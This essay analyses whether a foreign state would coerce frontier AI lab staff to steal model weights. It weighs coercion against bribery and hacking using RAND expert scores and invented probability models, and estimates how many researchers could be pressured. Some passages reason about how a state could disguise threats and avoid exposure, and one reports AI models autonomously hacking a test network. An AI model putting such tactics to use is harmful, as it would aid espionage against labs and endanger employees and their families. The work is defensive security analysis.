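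Hiring a lab's employees only partly substitutes for having an insider. People who change jobs can legally bring skills and general know-how, but not the weights, and what they remember goes out of date. Tromblay makes a similar point about thieves, and calls people who stay in their jobs and keep passing on information "uniquely damaging" because they keep the buyer up to date. To get such a source inside a frontier lab, a state still has to find a volunteer, pay someone or apply pressure.

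### What practitioners say about pressure

Paul Moore, once the FBI's senior China analyst, came closest to arguing explicitly that Chinese intelligence avoids threats. He held that Chinese services preferred to find people well disposed towards China and ask them for a little help with its development, and did not usually look for people with weaknesses to exploit, as Russian services did. If they work this way, a threat would spoil the goodwill on which the relationship depends.

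However, Moore's experience was mostly of the 1980s and 1990s, and Tromblay disputes another of his generalisations, that China relies on many people each collecting a small piece of information. In several later cases, Chinese organisations built an operation around acquiring one technology. A service that wants a specific technology has less reason to wait for someone to help willingly. The former officials who spoke to Harris and Harris described a ministry that starts with mild pressure and increases it, which is hard to reconcile with Moore's account unless practice has changed or varies between targets. Neither Moore nor those officials gave figures.

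The argument that coercion is riskier than bribery doesn't depend on who is right about Chinese habits. An engineer who takes a bribe has committed a crime and wants secrecy as much as the handler does, while one who has only been threatened has done nothing wrong and may want protection. If she reports the threat to the FBI, agents could watch her contacts or have her hand over false files. The state can reduce this risk by making her complicit early, but until she delivers something, she is a potential witness who knows what it wants.

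### The cost of suspicion

Believing too readily in coercion can do harm, because the easiest way to act on the belief is to suspect people by origin. The clearest evidence is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) built a database of 77 of its cases for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, published in MIT Technology Review. Of the 148 people charged, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of the others concerned academics accused of hiding links with Chinese institutions.

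*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 tenured or tenure-track researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for federal grants. The paper also tracked changes of affiliation across more than 200 million papers and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China.

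Neither finding isolates the effect of the programme. Worried people may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the movement to China had begun before 2018, as Chinese universities improved. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because it compares changes among ethnically Chinese students with changes among other students. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. The comparison measures the effect of worsening relations in general, not of the programme alone. Like the survey, it covers people at universities rather than staff at AI companies, who earn far more and have different reasons to stay.

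Even so, a modest effect would do considerable harm to labs that depend so heavily on Chinese-origin researchers. Someone who leaves under suspicion takes years of know-how along, possibly to a Chinese competitor. The United States made this mistake in 1950, when it took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

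Suspicion could also make coercion more effective. An engineer who gets a threatening call may not tell her employer if she expects the security team to cut off her access and her colleagues to avoid her. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of people would comply and 20 per cent would report, the state had about a 5 per cent chance of success. If fear of suspicion halved the reporting rate, that chance would rise to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 per cent. Xie, Lin and colleagues didn't ask about threats, but their finding on grants suggests that people who feel suspected keep their distance from the government.

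This argument is about how to respond, so it isn't evidence that coercion is rare. Harris and Harris could accept most of it, since they want faster clearances and continued foreign hiring, although their proposed questions about relatives would mainly affect people who already feel suspected.

### When one success is enough

Defenders of the coercion view can reply that coercion can be dangerous even if it is rare. If one engineer can be coerced into handing over the weights of the world's best model, that theft would be serious even if far more thefts involved hacking or payment. Security planners routinely prepare for unlikely events for this reason.

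How much coercion adds to the risk depends on how likely the state's other methods are to succeed. As an invented example, suppose that coercion has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, independently of everything else. If hacking and bribery already give the state a 90 per cent chance, coercion raises the total only to 90.5 per cent (1 − 0.10 × 0.95). If better defences have cut the other methods to 10 per cent, coercion raises the total to 14.5 per cent and accounts for nearly a third of it. A lab with weak defences therefore has more urgent things to fix, while one that has shut out hackers and watches for bribes has more reason to worry about threats. Many of the fixes are the same for bribery and coercion. For example, requiring a second person's approval to copy the weights works whether the first person has been bribed or threatened, and it doesn't require the lab to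 ask where employees' families live.

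## Would a state threaten staff rather than hack the lab or pay someone?

A spy service choosing a way into a lab has to weigh what each route might bring in against what it might cost, including the cost of getting caught. For any one route, the calculation is:

net value = p × V − C − q × D

Here p is the chance that the route gets the state what it wants, and V is what success is worth to the state. C is the money, staff and time the operation takes. Exposure, which has probability q, means that the other government learns of the operation and can tell who ran it. D is the damage exposure does, such as new sanctions, lost sources or better defences at the lab.

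For a rich state, the choice will usually depend more on p, q and D than on the low price of a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bribe costs $5 million, a threat costs nothing, and the state would pay $1 billion to avoid exposure. The threat saves $5 million, but the bribe is the better choice if the threat raises the chance of exposure by more than half a percentage point, because 0.005 × $1 billion is $5 million.

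V can also differ between routes. An employee who keeps passing on methods may be worth more over several years than a hacker who copies the weights of one finished model. A state can also combine routes, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real operations typically chain several techniques together. But each extra technique adds its own risk of alerting the lab, so adding a threat is worthwhile only if the expected gain outweighs the risk to the rest of the operation.

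### RAND's estimates of success

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives a baseline for p. It sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with limited security expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
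| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | up to $10,000 | professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields | a year | up to $10 million | many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | the most capable states, for their top priorities |

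China could operate at either of the top two levels, OC4 or OC5. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations reach OC5. If China's leaders come to value frontier AI as highly as Aschenbrenner expected, they might use one of those few OC5 operations against a lab. If they value it less, OC4 is the better assumption. The price of a bribe would matter more at OC4, because the $100 million job offer that Aschenbrenner imagined equals ten OC4 budgets but only a tenth of an OC5 budget.

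RAND asked experts how likely an attacker at each level would be to succeed with each of 38 techniques. The scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND calls coercion "extortion", and these are the scores for the most direct alternatives to it.

| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
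| Social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extortion (coercion) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribery or persuasion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Bribery and extortion get the same score at every level. In an ordinary state operation, both score lower than the two hacking techniques and higher than candidate placement. In a top-priority operation, all five techniques get the highest score, so p can't be used to rank them.

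Extortion also scores no higher at OC4 than at OC3. A criminal gang can threaten to hurt an engineer, while a state can legally arrest her relatives, yet the experts put both in the 60 to 80 per cent band. Harris and Harris's argument depends on the power of a state that controls the police and the hospitals. RAND's scores give little evidence that this power makes a threat much more likely to work, though a 20-point band could hide a real difference.

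The low scores at OC1 and OC2 are harder to explain, because RAND says that even a minor criminal can find someone's home and threaten to stab them. The most likely explanation is that a lone criminal could frighten an engineer but wouldn't know which one to frighten or what to ask for. If so, much of a state's advantage is knowledge of the target, which it would also need for a bribe.

### What a score of 4 means

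RAND counts any real step towards the weights as a success, so a score of 4 means that a threat has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of achieving such a step, not of delivering a model. If a theft took three steps, each with a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all three would be between 22 and 51 per cent. RAND's scores are also for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, the lowest of its five levels of defence. A frontier lab should be harder to steal from, though the flaws that a former OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris suggest that the difference hasn't always been large.

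The scores are also weak evidence of how often a state would choose a technique, because experts judged a state's willingness to use it only for cases when it was "necessary to steal model weights". A state that always had another way to steal them might never threaten anyone.

Another reason for caution is that only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others worked in information security. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, but their answers on human intelligence (spying that works through people) varied widely, and they disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about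 weaker attackers. The extortion scores for states, which matter most here, are therefore among the least certain in the study.

### A second panel

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put similar questions to a new panel for their 2026 study of algorithmic insights rather than weights. Twenty experts took part, ten in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by sending in their answers. Three had expertise in human-intelligence attacks. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious category of threat, ahead of every kind of hacking.

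The category covers seven techniques, including bribery, seduction, candidate placement and pressure on the company itself through investments or grants, so the panel's concern about it is not clear support for the view that coercion is a leading route. The study attributes that concern to employees giving away information in casual conversation, in conference talks and at social events, where a state can get it without threatening anyone.

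The study describes six techniques as new since RAND's earlier list. Two of them involve human intelligence, and neither relies on threats. One is the risk from former employees, who may not realise that what they know is secret. The other is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation so that the target reveals something without noticing. The entry on extortion is short and mostly refers back to the 2024 study. The examples of techniques that even amateurs could use include exposed passwords, former employees and social engineering, but not extortion.

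The main text says the full scores are in Appendix D, but that appendix describes how to divide a lab's secrets into separate compartments and contains no scores. The panel's view of extortion therefore can't be compared with the 2024 scores. The panel's general concern is still a good reason to think that going through people works better than hacking when a state wants an idea that one person can remember, but it doesn't show whether the state would do better to use a threat or a bribe.

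### Choosing between a threat and a bribe

If a threat and a bribe are about equally likely to work, the choice depends on the rest of the formula, including how long the source will remain useful. A willing spy has a reason to keep supplying information. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she objected to American policy in Central America. A coerced engineer wants the arrangement to end and has a strong reason to hand over as little as she can. The state can check stolen weights by running them, but a half-true account of a training method could waste months of its researchers' time. The state also has less leverage over her if her father dies or leaves the country.

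Paid sources can sell worthless material or stop once they have enough money. Once a coerced engineer has handed over one real secret, the threat of exposure can also keep her working. Threats are weakest before that first delivery, and they suit a single demand, such as one copy of the weights, better than years of quiet reporting.

The bigger difference is that a recruiter can hide which government is behind a bribe by paying it as consulting fees from an invented start-up, while threatening an engineer with the loss of her father's hospital bed reveals the government. A Chinese officer could still pose as a gangster and threaten to hurt her, or blackmail her over an affair, but he would have to give up the leverage that only a state has.

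The damage from exposure is harder to judge, and RAND says only that harsher tactics are more difficult and riskier. Congress has already responded to distillation, a lesser offence in which companies only queried a product. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill against the theft of American AI models, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). Proof that Beijing had threatened a sick man to steal from an American company would probably provoke a stronger reaction, especially if his daughter was willing to testify.

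China has long put up with bad publicity over its treatment of exiles, but it could still have good reasons to avoid publicity about threatening lab employees. News that it has threatened a dissident's family may frighten other dissidents into silence, which is the purpose of the threat, whereas news that it has threatened an engineer's family puts every lab on guard.

### Five approaches

The risk that someone reports the coercion rises quickly as a state threatens more people. Suppose a state threatens five engineers at a lab, each of whom independently has a 10 per cent chance of complying and a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach. The chance that at least one complies is 41 per cent (1 − 0.9^5), while the chance that at least one reports it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5).

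What the state really wants is a success that nobody reports. If each engineer either complies, reports or does neither, the chance of that is 0.8^5 − 0.7^5, which is only 16 per cent. The state can do better by approaching the engineers one at a time and stopping as soon as anyone complies or reports. It then has a 28 per cent chance of getting a success first, but a 55 per cent chance of getting a report first. (In the remaining 17 per cent of cases, all five do neither.)

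Disguise improves these odds considerably. Suppose a fake company approaches the same five engineers, who are as likely to comply or report as before, and investigators can trace only one report in four to the government behind it. Each approach then has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the state, and the chance of exposure over all five falls from 67 to 23 per cent. If the false story also made the engineers more willing to help, as RAND expects, disguise would give the state an even larger advantage.

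All of these rates are invented, and the reporting rate for threats could be well below 20 per cent, because a frightened engineer may keep quiet to protect her father. If it were 5 per cent, an undisguised threat would expose the state no more often than the disguised offer. The choice between threats and bribes therefore depends heavily on how many threatened people stay silent, and nobody has published a figure for that. An engineer may also stay silent without complying. If she stops answering her phone and hands over nothing, the threat has done the state little harm but hasn't got it what it wanted.

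### Cheaper hacking

Artificial intelligence has made hacking much easier in 2026, which gives a state less reason to threaten staff. The clearest evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's tests of OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. Only in April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network. The newer network had stronger controls, and AISI hadn't planted a way in for the models to find.

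GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. That is a twentieth of the budget that RAND allows an amateur. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

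The test conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a real lab. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public version. A Chinese agency would need to get round those safeguards or use a model of its own. If China is still about seven months behind, as Mahmood told Congress in April, it could have similarly capable models by mid-2027. Copying terabytes of weights out of a guarded data centre is also a different task from breaking into an office network.

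States were already good at hacking, and RAND's experts had given OC4 attackers top marks for both hacking techniques in the table. RAND also cites a 2023 statement by then-FBI Director Christopher Wray implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. AI therefore affects the cost and number of China's attempts more than its ability to make them. An intelligence service that can try a lab's network every day, at a few hundred dollars a time, has less reason to risk threatening an employee, who could call the FBI and later testify.

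RAND's warning about cost estimates applies here. A state has usually paid for its hacking tools long before it uses them on a particular target, so an extra operation costs far less than building the tools from nothing. The same is true of its police and hospitals. Threats are cheap, but for a state with a large hacking force they are not much cheaper than hacking.

### Harder targets

The tests also give labs a strong reason to improve their defences, and better defences could push states back towards recruiting or coercing staff. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center expects this shift. At the highest level of protection in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, no network connects the lab's compartments, and researchers in one don't know who works in another. An attacker who takes over every computer in one compartment learns nothing about the rest. To get more, the attacker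 has to recruit or coerce people in each compartment separately, or break into a hardened building.

Dividing a lab's secrets into compartments favours going through staff over hacking, and if done well may leave staff as the only way in, but it also makes that route much less likely to succeed. If the state needs one particular engineer in each of three compartments, and each has a 10 per cent chance of complying, as in the earlier example, the chance that all three comply is one in a thousand. If it approaches all three, the chance that at least one reports is 49 per cent.

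Tighter personnel checks could also make threats more attractive relative to bribes. Checks for debt, greed and divided loyalties screen out many of the people a recruiter could win over, but those who pass may include loyal, well-paid engineers with elderly parents in Shanghai. Threatening them might be the best way left for a state to reach the lab through its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly address this at their second-highest level, which requires staff with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion. The lab would then know whom to support before anyone threatened them. But the rule depends on staff trusting the lab with that information, and the surveys of Chinese-origin academics suggest that such trust could be scarce.

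Most of these measures are not yet in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the strictest could take years to build and might need government help. Until labs have them, improvements in network security will make any cooperative insider more valuable, and a state will usually have less trouble with a willing insider than with one it has threatened.

### A prize that loses value

The value of a stolen model also falls with time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a simple framework in which actors compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads. The paper is about keeping dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors, but the same logic applies to a government deciding whether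 to steal a model.

A state that could build an equivalent model itself next year gains only a year's lead by stealing one now. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same performance every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would take about $71 million of computing a year later, before counting any improvement in hardware. By then, the lab that trained the original would probably have released something better.

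A fall in the model's value hurts risky routes most, because the damage from exposure stays the same. As an invented example, suppose that a threat and a hack each have a 50 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of exposure. Exposure costs the state $500 million for the threat and $100 million for the hack, and the operations cost nothing. If the model is worth $400 million, the threat gains the state $100 million on average (0.5 × 400 − 0.2 × 500) and the hack gains $180 million. If the model is worth only $150 million, the threat loses $25 million on average, while the hack still gains $55 million.

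Fast turnover also makes speed important, and a threat can work faster than gradual recruitment. The conference scenario from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center took three years, longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier, while a threat could produce results in a week. But a source who stays in place and passes on each new method avoids this problem, and a willing source is more likely to last. Turnover therefore favours hacking to get weights and willing insiders to get methods, which leaves a fairly narrow role for threats.

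The value of a theft could rise again in two situations. The first is if the alternatives to theft become more expensive. Sytsma notes that tools such as export controls raise the cost of acquiring a capability, which delays rivals. These controls also make a stolen copy more valuable to a state that can't easily train its own model, and preventing distillation would have a similar effect. The second is if a model becomes good enough at AI research to help build its successor. CNAS describes AI systems beginning to accelerate their own development. A stolen copy of such a model could remain useful even after the original lab had moved ahead, and a few months' lead could be worth far more than it was in 2024.

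### When a threat would be the best choice

A threat makes most sense when the alternatives have failed and the state no longer cares much about exposure. The lab might have shut out the hackers, and the one engineer with the necessary access might have turned down a generous job offer. Relations with the United States might already be so bad that another scandal would hardly matter, or the technology might be so valuable that Beijing would accept almost any scandal to get it. A war over Taiwan could bring about several of these conditions at once. In calmer times, a careful intelligence service would try hacking the network, drawing information out of talkative researchers and paying people who want money before it threatened anyone's family.

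If a state uses coercion against a lab before then, the threat is more likely to come late in an operation than to start one, because a recruit who has already shared something can't report the threat without confessing. Such a threat works even on people with no family in China. It also lets the state stay disguised, because the fake start-up that paid the recruit can make the threat.

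## How many researchers a foreign state could put pressure on

A foreign state can threaten a lab employee only if the employee has something to lose in a place the state controls. Mahmood's testimony suggests that China could threaten many lab employees, because about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees there. That figure comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a study of people who published at a single academic conference in 2022. It recorded where these researchers had studied but not their citizenship or where their parents live, and most of them didn't work at a frontier lab. Estimating the number of exposed employees from this figure takes several more steps, some of which are guesses.

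### How the tracker counts

MacroPolo, the think tank behind the tracker, belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago and closed in 2025. It studied authors at the NeurIPS conference, which accepted 22 per cent of submitted papers in 2019 and 26 per cent in 2022. MacroPolo treated these authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

MacroPolo picked accepted papers at random and looked up every author, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. The 2019 sample had 175 papers and 675 authors, and the 2022 sample had 186 papers and 867 authors. MacroPolo's staff used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages to record each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer, and whether the author was still a student. They used the country of the first degree as a proxy for origin, so a Chinese-origin researcher in this data is anyone whose first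 degree is from a university in China, including Hong Kong.

On that definition, Chinese-origin researchers rose from 29 per cent of all authors in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* reports that, among researchers at American institutions, the Chinese-origin share rose from 27 to 38 per cent over the same period, and the US-origin share from 31 to 37 per cent.

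The one-point Chinese lead is within the margin of error, which MacroPolo puts at 7 per cent for the whole sample and a little more for subgroups, so the true figure for American institutions in 2022 could have been anywhere from about 31 to 45 per cent.

The group is also broader than it sounds. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) explains that in the 2019 edition, "US institutions" meant any with headquarters in the United States. That would have included a Microsoft researcher in Beijing, whom China could put pressure on directly, with little need to threaten relatives. The figures also included graduate students. MacroPolo calculated that removing all international students would cut the number of top-tier students in the country by more than 60 per cent and the whole American pool by nearly 20 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that a little under a third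 of the pool were students, most of whom had no lab secrets to give away.

MacroPolo also looked at the authors whom the conference chose to give talks (about the top 2 per cent). ITIF's figures imply that Chinese-origin researchers made up 10 per cent of this group worldwide in 2019 and 26 per cent in 2022, well below their 47 per cent of the wider sample. If frontier labs hire mainly from the very top, the 38 per cent figure could be too high for them.

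### Newer counts

Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has since revived the study. Its *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that the data came from OpenReview, the site through which authors submit their papers. AI tools processed the career histories that researchers enter there, and people checked the results. The sample is large enough to keep chance errors small, but the study could follow only authors with complete histories, who may differ from those who leave gaps.

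Carnegie found that the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States had risen by four percentage points since 2022. Counts in Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026) imply that the share is about 36 per cent. Of the 5,903 Chinese-origin authors in the sample, 21.2 per cent, or about 1,250, worked in the United States, out of 3,514 authors working there in all. Of those 3,514, 2,300 came from abroad, so roughly 1,050 came from countries other than China. The remaining 35 per cent or so had American first degrees.

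The 38 and 36 per cent figures do not establish that the share fell, because Carnegie's comparison figures for 2022 differ from MacroPolo's. Carnegie classes 46.3 per cent of all authors that year as Chinese-origin, and 31.8 per cent of those as working in the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the American share of all authors that year at 46.4 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about 32 per cent of researchers in the United States were of Chinese origin (0.463 × 0.318 / 0.464), which is just inside MacroPolo's margin of error. Carnegie also counted people by where they worked, not by where their employer had its headquarters.

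| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 (MacroPolo) | 2022 (MacroPolo) | 2022 (Carnegie) | 2025 (Carnegie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin, worldwide | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| At US institutions (MacroPolo) or in the US (Carnegie) | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin, among those in the row above | 27% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| US-origin, among the same people | 31% | 37% | – | 35% |

The 38 per cent figure is therefore dated but still about right for the conference, even though more Chinese graduates now stay at home. Carnegie found that 69 per cent of Chinese-origin authors worked in China in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022, and attributed the increase to a growing Chinese AI industry and tighter American visa rules. The Chinese-origin share in the United States still rose because Chinese universities now produce so many more of the field's researchers.

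### Who stayed

A changing total could also hide many arrivals and departures. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) took the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in the tracker's 2019 sample and looked up where each worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to institutions in other countries.

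This is close to the historical pattern, in which about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. The sample is small, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. It also doesn't cover people who arrived after 2019, when visas became harder to get.

A state has different leverage over a researcher who has been in the US for a decade than over a new arrival. The longer-term resident may have an American passport, a spouse and children in California, and no plan to go back, all of which put part of their life beyond Beijing's reach. But their parents are also ten years older and may depend more on a Chinese hospital. Sheehan and Zhuang didn't collect data on researchers' ties to the US or on their parents' circumstances.

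Of the ten who went back to China, two founded companies (one of them was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot), two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. If a researcher hopes for a similar career there, the state could threaten to withhold it even if their whole family has emigrated. Promising someone a professorship is recruitment rather than coercion, though, and a state that can offer one may not need to threaten anybody.

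### From conference authors to lab staff

People who publish at NeurIPS are an imperfect proxy for people who work at frontier labs. Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 41 worked at companies, 40 were university professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. More than half of the 41 worked for seven big technology firms. The seven include Google and Meta, which train frontier models, but also Apple and Tesla. At most 20 of the 87 therefore worked at other American companies, which would include OpenAI, Anthropic and hundreds of start-ups.

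Universities have also become more prominent at the conference. Herald Economy reports that three of the ten largest institutions in the 2022 ranking were companies (Google, Microsoft and Meta), while in 2025 Google was the only one. Researchers whose work is valuable enough to steal may be missing from the conference data because they may not be allowed to publish it. The data also leaves out most of the engineers who run a lab's computing clusters and the administrators who control its accounts. A state that wants the model weights may care more about these staff than about the scientists, and the tracker doesn't show where they studied.

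The best-known figures for a lab team concern the superintelligence group that Meta assembled in 2025, largely by hiring from its rivals. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reports that an X user posted a spreadsheet of the group's 44 members and credited it to an anonymous Meta employee. By that account, half were "from China", three quarters were first-generation immigrants and 40 per cent had come from OpenAI.

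It isn't clear what "from China" meant. Sohail, in *Meta's Superintelligence Team Currently Comprises Of 44 Employees*, describes the same 22 people as hailing from China in the headline and as "of Chinese origin" in a photo caption. They could be people who grew up in China, took their first degrees there or had names that looked Chinese to whoever made the list. A hand-picked group of 44 is also weak evidence about the thousands of others at Meta or about any other company. But it suggests that the share in a lab's most sensitive teams can be well above 38 per cent, which agrees with what one lab researcher told Harris and Harris.

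According to the same post, reported by NDTV, members earned an estimated $10 million to $100 million a year. If that is even roughly right, an ordinary bribe could tempt few of them.

Founders' biographies give a little more evidence. Zhang (2025) counted five people of Chinese descent among the 12 founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or 42 per cent. That is close to the tracker's figure, but the tracker classifies researchers by where they took their first degree, not by descent. Greg Yang, one of the five, comes from Hunan, in southern China, but MacroPolo's rules would classify him as a US-origin researcher because he studied at Harvard.

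### What gives a state leverage

Close relatives living in the country give a state the most leverage over a researcher, whatever passport the researcher holds. Assets there give it the next most. A state can freeze an apartment in Shanghai or a share in a family business, but losing an apartment is easier to bear than a parent's arrest, especially for someone on a Silicon Valley salary.

Citizenship gives a state less leverage. A Chinese citizen needs the Chinese government to renew their passport, and a refusal could make it hard to travel or to keep an American visa. The leverage is strongest when the person visits home, because the authorities can stop them leaving. It weakens once they become an American citizen, because they can at least ask the US government for help. Mahmood inferred that the vast majority of researchers with Chinese first degrees are Chinese nationals, but the tracker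 didn't record citizenship, and someone who graduated in Beijing in 2005 may have been an American citizen for years.

A person's birthplace, first degree and ethnicity are only clues to where their relatives might be, and don't in themselves give a state leverage. Each clue can mislead. For example, an ethnically Chinese researcher who was born in Chengdu but moved to Toronto at the age of six with her parents and grandparents may have no one left in China whom she would give up a secret to protect. A security team that screened by origin would look at her but miss her colleague from Ohio, whose wife is from Nanjing and whose parents-in-law still live there and look after his daughter every summer.

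Of the three, a first degree is probably the best clue, since most people who attend university in China grew up there and still had parents there when they went abroad at 22 or so. Ethnicity is the worst clue. Former officials told Harris and Harris that China's Ministry of State Security chooses whom to approach by ethnicity, but even if they are right, the ministry would have to rely on money, sentiment or blackmail to influence a third-generation Chinese American with no family in China.

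Press reports often blur these distinctions. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, for example, describes the 47 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees as being "from China". The difference hardly matters in a story about universities, but it matters more when the figure is used to estimate how many people might betray their employer.

None of these characteristics shows disloyalty. A foreign government might hurt an employee whose parents live in Shanghai, but having parents there makes her no more willing to help it. ITIF used the same 38 per cent figure as Mahmood but drew the opposite policy conclusion. It took the figure as a sign of how much American AI depends on these researchers, and argued for better security and easier visas instead of suspicion.

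### Iran, Russia and other states

Much less is known about staff with ties to other states that might threaten them. MacroPolo grouped Iran and Russia with Japan, India and Singapore under "Asia", and its published results don't separate them. Carnegie's newer data gives an upper limit. In Herald Economy's figures, China, the United States, Europe, India and South Korea account for 87 per cent of first degrees in the 2025 sample. The other 13 per cent covers Iran, Russia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Taiwan and everywhere else, so Iran and Russia probably each account for a few per cent at most.

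The Meta list supports the same conclusion. If three quarters of its 44 members were first-generation immigrants and half were from China, at least 11 came from other countries. NDTV reported that two people on the list were of Indian origin. Labs hire from much of the world, and a government that controls where an employee's relatives live has some leverage over that employee, even if it has never shown an interest in AI.

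A researcher's origin can also be a poor guide to which state has leverage over them. Russia allegedly threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers, and it could do the same to a Ukrainian engineer in San Francisco whose parents live under Russian occupation. A count by citizenship or first degree would list her under Ukraine instead of Russia.

A state may need to put pressure on only a few employees to attempt a theft. Suppose that 2 per cent of a lab's 1,000 technical staff had studied in Iran and that half of them had close family there. Iran could then put pressure on ten people, while China could perhaps put pressure on hundreds. Iran would have far fewer chances of finding someone with the right access, and less computing power to use a stolen model.

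### An illustrative estimate

The number of exposed employees at a lab is its technical staff multiplied by the share who are of Chinese origin and by the share of that group with close relatives or assets within the Chinese state's reach. If a hypothetical lab with 1,000 technical staff resembled the tracker's 2022 sample, 380 of them would be of Chinese origin. If half of those 380 had close relatives or assets that China could threaten, 190 would be exposed.

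The one-half figure is an assumption that isn't based on a survey. At 20 per cent the result is 76 people, and at 80 per cent it is 304. The origin share is also uncertain, so the table below repeats the calculation with the tracker's 2019 share, the share derived from Carnegie's 2025 data and the share on the Meta list.

| Chinese-origin share of 1,000 staff | 20% have relatives or assets in reach | 50% | 80% |
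|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (tracker, 2019) | 54 | 135 | 216 |
| 36% (Carnegie, 2025) | 72 | 180 | 288 |
| 38% (tracker, 2022) | 76 | 190 | 304 |
| 50% (Meta list) | 100 | 250 | 400 |

The estimate depends more on the assumption about relatives than on the choice of survey. Raising that assumption from 20 to 80 per cent quadruples the estimate, while the highest origin share in the surveys is less than twice the lowest. Better data on first degrees would therefore improve the estimate only a little. A lab could learn much more by asking its own staff, if they trusted it enough to answer.

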